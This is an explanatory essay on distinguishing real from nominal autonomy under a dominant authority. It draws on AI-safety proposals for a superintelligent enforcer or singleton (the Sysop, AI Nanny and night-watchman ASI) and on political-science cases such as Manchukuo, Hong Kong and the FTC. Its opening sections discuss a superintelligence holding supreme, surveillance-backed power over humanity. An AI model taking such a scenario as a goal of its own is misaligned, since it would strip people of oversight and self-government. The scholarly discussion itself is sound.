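# How to tell real autonomy from nominal autonomy under a dominant authority

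## Self-government under an enforcer that rarely intervenes

Nominal autonomy is self-government that exists in law or declaration, whether or not it exists in practice. Substantive autonomy is the ability to form one's own goals and carry them out, including goals that a stronger authority dislikes but has not forbidden. A province, client state or public agency can have a great deal of nominal autonomy and very little substantive autonomy, and outsiders may find it hard to tell. Its leaders hold meetings, pass budgets and issue rules, and the stronger authority rarely interferes. That may be because the authority is content to leave them alone, or because they have learned what not to try.

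The stronger the authority, the harder it is to tell real autonomy from nominal autonomy. An enforcer, as the term is used here, is an authority strong enough to stop any act of those beneath it, whether or not it does so. Governments only approximate this, since they miss things, run short of money and soldiers, and are sometimes defeated. Several writers on artificial intelligence have described a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that would come much closer. It would enforce a few rules everywhere and leave the rest to people.

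### A superintelligence with few rules

An early version is the Sysop (short for "system operator") scenario. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) expected a benevolent superintelligence to become a single operating system for the solar system, and later for all of human space. Many communities might live on top of it under their own rules, though Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look so familiar. The operating system would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse another sentient being. Otherwise its presence would be "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there". The Sysop was a prediction, not part of the definition of a friendly AI. Yudkowsky had written three months earlier, in the mailing-list message *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), that a friendly superintelligence would drop the arrangement if it failed and would never adopt it if it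 was unnecessary.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a more active and more temporary guardian. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. It would work to abolish disease and scarcity, and it would block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Goertzel also wanted it to be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and required to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

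In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a general concept that covers both. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both qualify. A singleton may contain a huge variety of independent agents who pursue their own ends. Bostrom adds that if it is a superintelligent machine, it might only enforce certain background conditions, and people might hardly notice it from day to day.

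The idea is still discussed, now usually under a name taken from Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", a government that protects people from force and theft and does little else. In Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), the superintelligence keeps the peace between countries and leaves ordinary crime to them. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the superintelligence would tell the Russian government that the invasion could not succeed, and a rational government would back off. The historical records would then contain a warning but no battle or punishment. If the Russian government could foresee the warning, it might never prepare to invade, and the records might not contain even a warning.

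*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, extends the proposal to other stars. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a nightwatchman to enforce a narrow code that requires respect for property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Beyond that, settlers could govern themselves however they wished.

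Two participants in a mailing-list exchange disagreed about whether people under such an arrangement would really govern themselves. Brian Atkins, in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001), likened the Sysop to the Constitution of the United States, which prevents certain things from happening but doesn't limit what develops on top of it. Anders Sandberg, to whom Atkins was replying, saw the Sysop as an enlightened despot. Sandberg worried that no finite computation could identify every danger in advance, so an enforcer serious about safety would have to confine people to a small part of the technologies and cultures otherwise open to them.

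Atkins replied that the Sysop could simulate anything new to find out what it did, but this answers the argument only if simulation can settle such questions. Sandberg was right, though, that an enforcer with few rules can still be intrusive. Forethought concedes that the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system to enforce its narrow code. Neyman's night watchman starts with invasions and bioterrorism but ends up also policing premature claims to space, entrenched authoritarianism and extortion in negotiations. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how free people are under them, and another measure is needed.

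### Two components of autonomy

Political scientists have studied a smaller version of this problem for decades, because government agencies operate under legislatures that created them and can cut their funds. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2024), in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, reviewed the competing definitions and settled on one that requires both independent goal formation and the capacity for effective action.

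Independent goal formation means that the agency has aims as a body, which its members recognise and endorse, and that these aims do not simply derive from outsiders' demands. An office whose factions each answer to a different outside patron therefore has virtually no autonomy, even though it has many goals.

An agency's capacity to act depends partly on resources such as money, staff, expertise and a legal mandate. It also depends on how others can interfere. They can block an action beforehand, for instance by refusing funds, reverse it afterwards, or let it stand and punish the agency through budget cuts or dismissals.

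Caughey and colleagues differ from Daniel Carpenter, whose history of American federal agencies shaped much of their account, on whether autonomy requires disagreement. Under Carpenter's definition, an autonomous agency must want something different from what politicians and organised interests want. Caughey and colleagues object that an agency would then lose its autonomy as soon as it persuaded everyone else. They consider an agency that agrees with the legislature autonomous if it reached its position through a process that could have led to a different one. Although they accept that autonomy without conflict may be impossible to observe, they treat this as a problem of measurement rather than definition. They also treat autonomy as a matter of degree, since no institution is wholly independent of everyone around it.

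Both components carry over from agencies to communities, and the definition of substantive autonomy at the start contains them. It adds a restriction to goals that the enforcer "dislikes but has not forbidden". Success in pursuing goals that the enforcer shares tells us little, because the enforcer had no reason to object. Failure in pursuing forbidden goals tells us only that the enforcer enforces. The informative region lies in between. (Philosophers of personal autonomy use "substantive autonomy" for something else, namely theories on which an autonomous person's values must have a particular content, such as self-respect.)

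Punishment is the hardest of the three constraints to study, because a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Such a threat is one form of the *shadow of hierarchy*, the influence a higher authority has on negotiations and choices merely because it could step in. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) describes how this works when European industries regulate themselves. Legislators either threaten to pass an unwelcome law unless firms change their behaviour, or offer them an inducement to change. The firms then estimate how likely the legislators are to act, and in what way, and decide whether to comply. In the collection of studies that the paper introduces, research on the paper and PVC industries found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to adopt voluntary standards.

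Héritier and Lehmkuhl ask whether the threat of government intervention makes self-regulation more effective. Any such effect makes autonomy harder to measure, because an act that looks like self-government may be partly the government's doing. Firms under a superintelligent enforcer would not doubt its ability to act, but they would still have to guess what it might object to. A published list of rules would settle that only for those who believed the list was complete.

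### Ten communities

In a simple example, ten self-governing communities each choose one of eight policies, labelled A to H. The policies might be ways of bringing up children or regulating genetic engineering, but their content does not matter here. With no enforcer, two communities choose A, two choose G, and one chooses each of the other six.

In case 1, an enforcer arrives and bars only H. The community that wanted H moves to G, and everyone else carries on as before.

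The published rule in case 2 is the same, but people do not trust that it covers everything the enforcer will act against. Five communities would have chosen E, F, G or H, but they fear that the enforcer will intervene against anything resembling H, so they choose D, which looks safe. The rule required only one of the five to change its choice. The other four gave up policies that the rule allowed, which is a case of *anticipated reaction*, in which people fit their choices to what they expect a stronger party to tolerate.

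In Case 3, the communities make the same choices because of their own tastes, which differ from those of the communities described so far. Six of them prefer D and would choose it even if no enforcer existed.

In case 4, six communities prefer D just as sincerely, and none of them is afraid. But they prefer it because the enforcer shaped their wishes, perhaps through what it taught them or let them hear about.

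| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Case 1: only H barred | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Case 2: five retreat out of fear | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3: six want D anyway | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 4: the enforcer shaped their wishes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An outside observer could not tell cases 2, 3 and 4 apart, even with the rulebook, a complete list of the communities' choices and the enforcer's log of interventions, which is empty in all three. This is usually called observational equivalence, meaning that different explanations predict the same visible behaviour.

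The cases differ in which of the two components, if either, is impaired. The frightened communities in case 2 still have goals of their own but can't act on them without expecting punishment. The communities in case 4 can do everything they want, but their ability to form goals has been damaged. Case 3 has neither fault, at least on the account that Caughey and colleagues give, because agreement with a powerful neighbour is compatible with autonomy. Someone who counts mere exposure to another's unchecked power as domination would disagree. Real situations will also be mixtures. Even in case 2, one of the six communities at D was there from the beginning and is not afraid of anything.

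Scholars and AI researchers have proposed several signs that might tell these situations apart. These include the formal powers a community holds, the options it could take and complete, the options it actually pursues, and how much results vary across communities. A more ambitious approach compares what people do with what they would do if the enforcer were absent or different. Another is to look for defiance when the weaker party wanted something the stronger one opposed. Caughey and colleagues recommend case studies of such clashes as one indicator of an agency's autonomy.

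Even if these signs worked well, they would not show how much autonomy is good. Yudkowsky came to the idea of the Sysop by considering an "evil polis", a community of minds running on computers, behind defences that nobody can break, whose rulers create and torture trillions of victims. Nobody outside can prevent, reverse or punish what the rulers do. The polis would score very high on the measures of autonomy that political scientists apply to agencies, but its victims have no autonomy at all.

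Removing the enforcer might not leave communities more autonomous in the long run. Yudkowsky argues that if every community has its own superintelligence, one of them will eventually attack and conquer every neighbour that lacks impregnable defences. But Bostrom points out that when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad, and there are no neighbouring states that could invade, take in emigrants or serve as an example of something better. How to weigh these dangers is a moral and political question. Most people will be glad that the enforcer barred policy H in the example if H is torture, but not if it is an unusual religion, even though the ten communities make the same moves in both cases.

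## Independence on paper and independence in fact

A community's formal powers are the easiest sign of autonomy to check, because they are usually written down. International lawyers have long had to ask how much such documents prove when deciding whether a territory counts as a state. A territory can have a flag, a constitution and a cabinet while officials in another capital make its decisions.

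### Formal and actual independence

James Crawford's *The Creation of States in International Law*, a standard work, distinguishes formal from actual independence. A territory has formal independence if its own authorities hold the legal power to govern it, at home and in foreign affairs. It has actual independence if those authorities also have at least a minimum of real governing power.

A territory lacks formal independence if another state claims a right to govern it, or to intervene in it at its own discretion, without asking for consent. Treaties, foreign military bases and a customs union with a neighbour do not count against formal independence, because they leave the legal power to govern with the territory. Limits in the territory's own constitution do not count against it either.

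A territory lacks actual independence if outsiders systematically override its government on a wide range of important matters over a long period. Crawford was also suspicious of governments set up under foreign military occupation. But a state does not lose its actual independence by being small or poor, by joining an alliance, or by following a stronger friendly state's lead in foreign policy. Nearly every government gives way to a stronger one now and then, so very few states would count as independent if any outside influence disqualified them. An ally can also weigh the disadvantages of the alliance and change its mind, which a puppet government cannot do.

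When the evidence is unclear, international law has traditionally favoured a finding of independence. *General legal characteristics of States* (Spiermann, 2015) discusses Crawford's list of these characteristics. One is that courts will not presume limits on a state's freedom of action, although Crawford thought this presumption had become less important. Judges need some rule of this kind because they have to reach a verdict, but it does not help determine whether a particular government is acting freely or out of fear.

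By Crawford's standards, whether communities under a superintelligent enforcer were formally independent would depend on what the enforcer claimed a right to do. If it could only enforce a published list of rules that bound everyone, its authority would resemble that of international law, which independent states also live under. If it kept a right to intervene whenever it saw fit, the communities would not be formally independent, even if it rarely used that right.

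### Manchukuo

Manchukuo had the form of a state but very little independence. In September 1931 the Japanese army used an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway as a pretext to invade Manchuria, in north-eastern China. By the time a League of Nations commission arrived to investigate the following April, Manchukuo had been set up there, headed by the former boy emperor Pu Yi.

The commission, led by the British diplomat Lord Lytton, looked at who held office and who made the decisions. The prime minister and his ministers were Chinese, but Japanese officials headed the boards of general affairs, which had the most actual power, and nearly 200 Japanese worked in the central government alone. The commission concluded that Japanese officials and advisers held the main political and administrative power. Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* quotes its finding that the state could not have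 come into being without Japanese troops and officials. *Manchurian Dispute*, a newspaper summary from 1932, reports that the commission saw no general Chinese support for the new government, which local Chinese people regarded as an instrument of the Japanese.

This evidence was hard to collect. *The Manchurian Incident, the League of Nations* describes how Japan and Manchukuo kept the commission away from ordinary citizens on the pretext of protecting its members. Lytton told reporters that witnesses had risked their lives to meet the commission secretly. Many other people sent written complaints. An investigator who relied on public statements would have missed most of this evidence.

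The Lytton Report condemned Manchukuo, but it accepted that an autonomous government could have foreigners in office. Its tenth chapter proposed an autonomous Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty with foreign advisers, a substantial proportion of them Japanese. Two foreigners would have had extensive powers over the police and the finances while the new regime established itself. The commission required all of them to regard themselves as servants of the government that employed them. It quoted a Japanese minister, Count Uchida, who had pointed out that Japan itself employed more than 500 foreigners in about 1875. Once a local gendarmerie was ready, the commission wanted all other armed forces, Chinese and Japanese, to leave.

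So the commission cared about whom the officials obeyed and whose soldiers backed them, neither of which appears on an organisation chart. It could find this out because Japan ruled Manchukuo through people whom others could identify. A stronger power that needed no garrison or advisers would leave much less evidence.

### The Austro-German customs union

A case from 1931 was harder because the stronger state had not yet interfered. That March, Germany and Austria agreed on a plan for a customs union. Article 88 of the Treaty of Saint-Germain, Austria's peace treaty after the First World War, required Austria to avoid any act that might compromise its independence unless the Council of the League of Nations consented. The Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether the union was compatible with this article and with a related protocol of 1922. The Court found by eight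 votes to seven that the union was incompatible with the protocol, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1931).

The Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti, in *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*, agreed with the majority's conclusion but not with its reasons. For Anzilotti, a state is independent if it has no authority above it except that of international law. It is dependent only if another state has a legal right to impose its will. Obligations to other states, and the ways in which countries depend on one another in practice, may severely restrict a state's freedom without affecting its independence. The peace treaty called Austria independent even though it placed heavy economic and military restrictions on the country.

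On this definition the customs union would have left Austria's independence intact. The two states would have taken on identical obligations as equals, so the treaty could not have made either the other's legal superior. But Article 88 also covered acts that merely endangered Austria's independence. Anzilotti treated the danger as a question of fact, and here he looked beyond the text of the agreement. Both countries already had a strong movement for political union, based on a common language and culture and encouraged by Austria's economic difficulties. Germany's economy was so much larger that Austria's would probably come to depend on it. Anzilotti admitted that the Court had too little information on this last point, but thought that a customs union would strengthen the movement for political union in any case. He added that a similar agreement between Austria and Czechoslovakia would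 probably have raised no difficulty.

If Anzilotti was right, the same agreement could be safe with one partner and dangerous with another, so nobody could judge it from its wording. His prediction of danger was never tested, because the two governments had dropped the plan two days before the Court gave its opinion.

Anzilotti also noted that Article 88 gave Austria no rights and only imposed obligations. Unlike other states, Austria was not free to give up its independence, because the treaty was meant to keep it separate for the sake of Europe as a whole. Many Austrians wanted union with Germany, and for them the guarantee of formal independence limited what their country could choose.

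### Scoring the powers of regions

Lytton's commission spent weeks in a single territory. Nobody could do that for every self-governing region, so researchers who compare hundreds of them usually rely on laws. The most detailed comparison is the Regional Authority Index, presented in *Measuring Regional Authority*, in which Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2016) scored regional governments in 81 countries for every year from 1950 to 2010. They included governments between the national and local levels with an average population above 150,000, and made exceptions for unusual places such as Greenland.

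The index has five dimensions of self-rule, meaning authority within the region, and five of shared rule, meaning the region's part in governing the whole country.

| Dimension | What earns the highest score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rule** | | |
| Institutional depth | A regional administration whose decisions the centre cannot veto | 0–3 |
| Policy scope | Authority over several major policy areas, plus immigration or citizenship | 0–4 |
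| Fiscal autonomy | Power to set the base and rate of a major tax | 0–4 |
| Borrowing autonomy | Borrowing without restrictions from the centre | 0–3 |
| Representation | A directly elected assembly, and an executive chosen in the region | 0–4 |
| **Shared rule** | | |
| Law making | Strong regional representation in a powerful national chamber | 0–2 |
| Executive control | Routine meetings with the centre that reach binding decisions | 0–2 |
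| Fiscal control | A veto over how the country distributes its tax revenue | 0–2 |
| Borrowing control | A veto over the rules on public borrowing | 0–2 |
| Constitutional reform | A veto over changes to the constitution | 0–4 |

To score a region, coders read its constitution, statutes and other laws, and compare them with academic studies and the opinions of country experts. They score each of the ten dimensions for each year and add the results, up to a maximum of 18 points for self-rule and 12 for shared rule. For a country's score, they weight the regions by population and add up the tiers if there is more than one. The yearly scores are useful because regional powers change often. The opening chapter of the accompanying book, *Transparency in Measurement* (2016), counts more than 1,300 changes in 62 countries.

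Many earlier studies judged regional autonomy by money, usually the regions' share of public spending. But a region may spend a lot on things the central government has ordered, as with conditional grants. Uruguay's departments had about twice the share of government spending that Bolivia's had, but less authority over taxes.

Schakel (2008), in *Validation of the Regional Authority Index*, compared an earlier, eight-dimension version of the index with seven other indices of decentralisation. Because the indices covered different countries, Schakel ran four separate factor analyses, which show whether several measures vary together. In each analysis, a single underlying factor explained at least 75 per cent of the variation, and the Regional Authority Index was closely related to that factor.

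The most consistent source of disagreement was local government, which most of the other indices included. Luxembourg, for instance, has no regional tier, but its municipalities have exclusive authority over birth, marriage and death certificates, so Daniel Treisman's index gave it one point out of three, the same score as Australia and Russia. A few disagreements were about what the law was. One index recorded that Poland's central government could not override or suspend lower levels, which Schakel concluded was a mistake.

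These results are good evidence that the index measures much the same thing as the other seven indices, but weaker evidence that it measures how regions work in practice, because all eight rest largely on constitutions, laws and the structure of institutions. If a government routinely ignored its own constitution, the indices could all be wrong in the same direction.

### Regions under dictatorship

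Latin American dictators seldom abolished regional governments, so coders had to decide how to score the ones that survived. In *The RAI travels to Latin America*, Niedzwiecki, Chapman Osterkatz and colleagues (2018) scored 27 countries in the region. They deliberately measured legal authority because they wanted to study how dictatorship affects regional powers, and could not have done so if the scores already included a judgement about dictatorship. For a similar reason, they left out personal influences such as a leader's charisma.

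In some cases, however, the coders considered practice as well as the constitutional text. Peru's 1979 constitution gave regions the power to tax, but the legislature never passed the laws needed to put this into effect, so the coders gave the regions no credit for it. Argentina's constitution reserved federal intervention in the provinces for emergencies, but presidents used it so routinely to remove governors that the coders lowered the provinces' scores.

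The coders also distinguished between dictatorships. Argentina's provincial institutions stayed in place after the 1955 coup and kept the highest score for representation. The military regimes of 1966 and 1976 replaced elected governors with their own appointees, and the score fell to zero. Brazil received intermediate scores under military rule. Its generals removed about a quarter of the governors in 1964 alone, and later had state assemblies choose governors from a list drawn up by the central government, but they never cancelled elections outright.

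In Mexico, voters had directly elected state governors since 1917, but the president could remove them. The coders therefore treated the governors as partly central appointees until 1989, when a candidate from outside the ruling party, the PRI, won in Baja California for the first time. The coders changed the score because of this result, without any new law. It was the most useful kind of evidence because the ruling party disliked the outcome but let it stand.

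The index had no such check on Cuba. By 2010, the coders classed Cuba with Argentina and Brazil as a country whose regions had both elected assemblies and elected executives. In a one-party state, having those bodies is weak evidence that a province could pursue a goal the party disliked. Regional taxing and borrowing powers depend even less on the political system. Niedzwiecki and colleagues found that these powers were relatively unaffected when democracy broke down, perhaps because rulers could weaken support for the opposition by keeping public money flowing.

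### Hong Kong before and after 2020

Hong Kong is a harder case because its legal powers were unusually wide and many of them still exist. Britain handed the territory to China in 1997. The Basic Law, which serves as Hong Kong's constitution, promised it "a high degree of autonomy", with its own courts, currency, taxes and immigration controls. Beijing kept defence and foreign affairs.

Applying the index's published rules to Hong Kong gives a rough score for self-rule, though trained coders might settle some points differently.

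| Dimension | Position before 2020 | Before 2020 | After 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional depth | Own government, but Beijing can invalidate some laws | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| Policy scope | Economy, education, welfare, police and immigration | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Fiscal autonomy | Sets its own taxes and sends none to Beijing | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Borrowing autonomy | Needs no permission, but must try to avoid deficits | 2 of 3 | 2 |
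| Representation | Voters directly elect half the legislature; a local committee selects the chief executive, whom Beijing appoints | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| **Self-rule** | | **15 of 18** | **14** |

The scale has no score for an assembly that voters only partly elect. The table lists Hong Kong's assembly as directly elected before 2021 and indirectly elected afterwards.

The changes between the two columns came from Beijing. In June 2020 the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress passed a national security law for Hong Kong without a vote in the city's own legislature. The law created crimes such as secession, subversion and collusion with foreign forces. It set up an office of the central government in the city, outside the control of Hong Kong's authorities, and had the chief executive designate the judges for national security cases. (Formal guarantees for courts can differ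 from their actual independence just as guarantees for territories can.)

In March 2021 Beijing rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. It enlarged the legislature from 70 seats to 90 but cut the number of directly elected members from 35 to 20, and a new committee began to vet every candidate.

Whether all this broke the Basic Law is disputed. Article 23 provided that Hong Kong would pass laws against treason, secession and subversion "on its own", and critics argue that Beijing took over a task that belonged to the city. The Chinese government answers that national security is always the central government's responsibility. The election rules raise a similar problem. For three decades, annexes to the Basic Law had given Hong Kong's legislature a veto on paper, by requiring two-thirds of its members to endorse any change in how the city chose its leaders. In 2021 Beijing replaced the annexes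 without asking the legislature.

The one-point fall in Hong Kong's self-rule score understates these events. In the UK government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), the foreign secretary was still describing developments in the second half of 2025 that undermined the city's political autonomy and pluralism. The score fell so little because Hong Kong still sets its taxes, runs its schools and controls its border. The biggest change was that using its political institutions to oppose Beijing became more dangerous.

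The shared-rule half of the index would have given more warning. Hong Kong had almost no say in governing China, and the National People's Congress could interpret or amend the Basic Law without the city's consent. Anyone could have read this in the text when China adopted it in 1990, though the text didn't show whether or when Beijing would use the power.

### The American certification

The United States government has to give a yes-or-no answer on Hong Kong's autonomy. Since 1992, American law has allowed it to treat Hong Kong separately from the rest of China, for example in trade. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of State report regarding the autonomy of Hong Kong*, the secretary of state must certify at least once a year whether the territory still warrants the treatment it received before July 1997. The assessment has to cover matters as different as export controls, extradition, government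 decision-making and freedom of speech, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of State Report Regarding the Autonomy of Hong Kong*.

In May 2020, after Beijing announced its plan for the security law but before it passed the law, the secretary certified that Hong Kong no longer qualified for separate treatment. President Trump ended much of that treatment by executive order in July. Later reports have been more mixed. In a report covering most of 2023, the U.S. State Department (2024) found new Chinese actions inconsistent with the Basic Law, but also "key differences" between Hong Kong and the mainland in areas such as commercial policy and internet freedom. In March 2025 the secretary again certified that the territory did not warrant separate treatment, according to a fact sheet reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. sanctions officials for undermining Hong Kong’s autonomy*.

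The latest report, on conditions in 2025, came out in April 2026. The Hong Kong government rejected it as slanderous and politically motivated (China Daily, 2026). The Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) replied that the city enjoys a high degree of autonomy under "one country, two systems", repeating what the Basic Law promised. Both sides accept that the promise was made but disagree about whether Beijing has kept it.

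The certification is also part of American trade and foreign policy, which makes it difficult to treat as a measurement of autonomy. In July 2026 Trump let the national emergency behind the 2020 order expire. China's commerce ministry called this a step in carrying out what the two countries had agreed in trade talks, according to AFP's *US ends its state of emergency over Hong Kong security threat* (2026). The State Department told the AP that the rest of the order remained in effect, including the finding that Hong Kong was not autonomous enough for separate treatment. The campaign group Hong Kong Watch argued that the city's autonomy was more compromised than when the emergency began. A researcher who used American sanctions as an indicator of autonomy would have recorded an improvement that neither the State Department nor Hong Kong Watch had reported.

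### Autonomy without a statute

Formal measures can also miss real autonomy. French-speaking Swiss citizens have no autonomy statute, but they are the majority in several cantons, which have the same extensive powers as the others. A list of special autonomous regions would leave out these cantons.

Koos and Keulman (2025), in *Beyond autonomous regions*, built an index to find groups in this position. They used mapping software to measure how closely the areas where regional minorities live match countries' main administrative units. They combined the result with a measure of decentralisation, because a minority gains little from having its own province if the province has no powers. Measured this way, minority self-government had the same pacifying effect as other measures of political equality. Earlier research had not established that territorial autonomy reduces ethnic tension, possibly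 because researchers had classed some self-governing minorities as having no autonomy.

The new index still measures opportunity. It shows whether a minority has its own province and whether that province has real powers, but not whether the minority's leaders dare to use them. It also covers only territory that the state has marked out, so it leaves out other kinds of self-rule. Lauth (2023) introduces nine case studies of local groups whose rules grew out of their own communities, and Abkhazia runs its own government on land that nearly every state regards as part of Georgia.

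The ten communities have the same legal powers in all four cases, so an index of formal authority would give them the same scores throughout. The index would be more useful if their charters differed. A clause allowing the enforcer to veto a community's decisions or rewrite its charter would be a real limit on that community's independence, even if the enforcer had never used the power. The absence of such a clause is much weaker evidence of independence than its presence is of a limit, because the enforcer could ignore the charter. To learn whether a community can use the powers it has on paper, an observer needs a case in which it tried, as the voters of Baja California did in 1989.

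## Why submission can look like freedom

A community that expects the enforcer to stop it from doing something will usually not try to do it, so a revealing case like the one in Baja California may never arise. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this problem in the 1930s as "the rule of anticipated reactions" and returned to it in a chapter on influence in *Man and His Government* (1963).

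### The rule of anticipated reactions

Friedrich's main example was British foreign policy. Someone had asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the Foreign Office, how much public opinion influenced its decisions. Crowe could think of only one instance, a dispute over Venezuela, in which public opinion had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy.

Friedrich thought that Crowe had overlooked most of the influence. Almost every day, officials discussed how Parliament or the public would react to some move, and by guessing correctly they avoided having to reverse it later. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to make Britain's position clear because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight alongside France and Russia. The public had not yet reacted, but the reaction Grey expected affected the most important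 decision of his career.

Under Friedrich's rule, if somebody has forced a government to reverse even one decision, an observer may infer that they probably influence many other decisions that the government never has to reverse. Crowe mentioned Venezuela to show how little public opinion mattered, but under this rule the case suggests the opposite.

The inference is only probable, since a public that cares about Venezuela may be indifferent to everything else. It also requires at least one visible reversal. If people always guess correctly what an enforcer will accept, there will be no reversals, and an observer can't apply the rule.

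### A model without vetoes

A small model makes the difficulty precise. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 100. An agent, which could be a community, an agency or a court, most wants policy *a*. The enforcer most wants policy *e*, its ideal point, but tolerates anything within a distance *t* of it. The agent knows both *e* and *t* and would rather settle for a tolerated policy than provoke a veto. It therefore chooses:

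- *a*, if *a* lies between *e* − *t* and *e* + *t*;
- *e* + *t*, if *a* is higher than that;
- *e* − *t*, if *a* is lower than that.

Suppose the enforcer's ideal point is 40 and its tolerance is 15, so it accepts anything from 25 to 55. An agent that wants 55 chooses 55, and so does an agent that wants 80, because 55 is the closest policy the enforcer will accept. The observer sees the same policy and no vetoes in both cases, although the first agent got what it wanted and the second gave up 25 points.

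The enforcer would log no vetoes at any other level of tolerance either. With a tolerance of 0, every agent has to choose 40, while with a tolerance of 60, the enforcer accepts the whole line and every agent does as it likes. Caughey and colleagues make the same point about government agencies, citing earlier work by Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins. An agency that obeys perfectly, and so is never punished, looks identical to one that nobody can control.

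In many formal models of bureaucracy, autonomy means the size of the tolerated range, or "zone of acceptance", which is 30 points wide in the example. An observer who sees only the agents' choices cannot work out how wide this range is.

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) measures one actor's power over another as the difference between two probabilities. If the Senate has a 40 per cent chance of raising taxes after the president appeals for an increase on television, and a 10 per cent chance without the appeal, the president's power over that vote is 0.3. A researcher needs both probabilities to calculate this, but can observe only one of them if an enforcer's wishes and tolerance never change.

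Dahl also required the powerful actor to do something before the other responds. This requirement fits a televised appeal better than an anticipated reaction, in which the enforcer may do nothing. To use Dahl's measure here, a researcher has to compare how agents behave when the enforcer wants or tolerates different things.

### Moving the enforcer

In the model, an observer can learn more if the enforcer's ideal point or tolerance changes while the agents' own wishes stay the same.

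| Enforcer | Tolerated range | Agent wanting 45 chooses | Agent wanting 55 chooses | Agent wanting 80 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal 40, tolerance 15 | 25–55 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Ideal rises to 50 | 35–65 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Ideal falls to 30 | 15–45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Tolerance grows to 25 | 15–65 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Tolerance shrinks to 5 | 35–45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

If the ideal point rises or the tolerance grows, the agent at 55 that wanted 55 stays there, and the one that wanted 80 moves to the new limit of 65. If the ideal point falls or the tolerance shrinks, both retreat to 45. Their retreat shows that the enforcer constrains both of them now, but not which of them it constrained before. Watching what people do when the limits loosen is therefore a better way to find out how free they already were.

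The agent that wants 45 is still subject to the enforcer, even though it does not move in any row. If the enforcer's ideal point fell to 20, the agent would have to settle for 35. When an agent stays put, we learn that it was comfortable within the existing limits, but not whether it could have resisted tighter ones.

The test also depends on what agents believe. Suppose the agent that wants 80 wrongly thinks the enforcer's tolerance is 5, and so chooses 45. If the tolerance grows from 15 to 25 but the agent doesn't hear of it, or doesn't believe it, the agent will stay at 45. An observer who knew about the change would then wrongly conclude that the agent was content with 45, when it was staying there out of fear.

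In case 2, five of the ten communities have retreated to D out of fear. If the enforcer could convince everyone that it would act only against H, four of the five would return to the policies they originally wanted, and the one that wanted H would move to G. In case 3, all six communities at D would stay because they like it, but the six in case 4 would also stay, because the enforcer has shaped their wishes. Loosening the limits, or even removing the enforcer, can therefore reveal that communities chose D out of fear, but it may not reveal that the enforcer shaped their wishes.

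### The Federal Trade Commission

Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, applied a test of this kind to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency responsible for consumer protection and fair competition. They compared the theory that agencies operate independently of the legislature with the theory that Congress controls their decisions.

Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) explains why the usual evidence could not show whether Congress controlled agencies. Those who thought agencies were independent pointed out that Congress seldom held oversight hearings, paid little attention to appointments and budgets, and often knew little about what agencies were doing. Weingast and Moran replied that a Congress in firm control would behave in much the same way. Its committees could reward obedient agencies with money,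 influence appointments before they became public, and have their staff monitor agencies informally. Hearings would then serve mainly to punish agencies that disobeyed, and the more agencies feared this punishment, the less often Congress would need to use it.

The FTC was a good case because it was notorious for its independence. During the 1970s it sued the largest oil companies and cereal manufacturers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. In 1979 Congress turned against it. Senators criticised the agency in public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the rule on children's advertising, stopped the most controversial investigations and gave itself a veto over the agency's rules. Congress appeared to be regaining control of an agency that had escaped it.

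Weingast and Moran argued that the FTC had been following the wishes of the Senate subcommittee that supervised it, and that the subcommittee had then changed. Most of the rules that caused the outcry had begun in Congress or after Congress prodded the agency. As late as 1977, members were still criticising the FTC for moving too slowly.

The researchers measured what senators wanted using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group that scores members of Congress on their support for its programme. These ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. The researchers measured what the agency did by how it divided its cases among the laws it enforced. If the FTC followed its subcommittee, a more liberal subcommittee should have led to more cases under new consumer laws, such as the Truth in Lending Act, and fewer under older laws.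 The older laws included the Robinson-Patman Act, which protected small businesses, and the laws on labelling fur, wool and textiles.

The figures for 1964 to 1976 fit this pattern in all three types of case that Weingast and Moran examined. In the model's terms, the agent followed the enforcer's ideal point as it moved.

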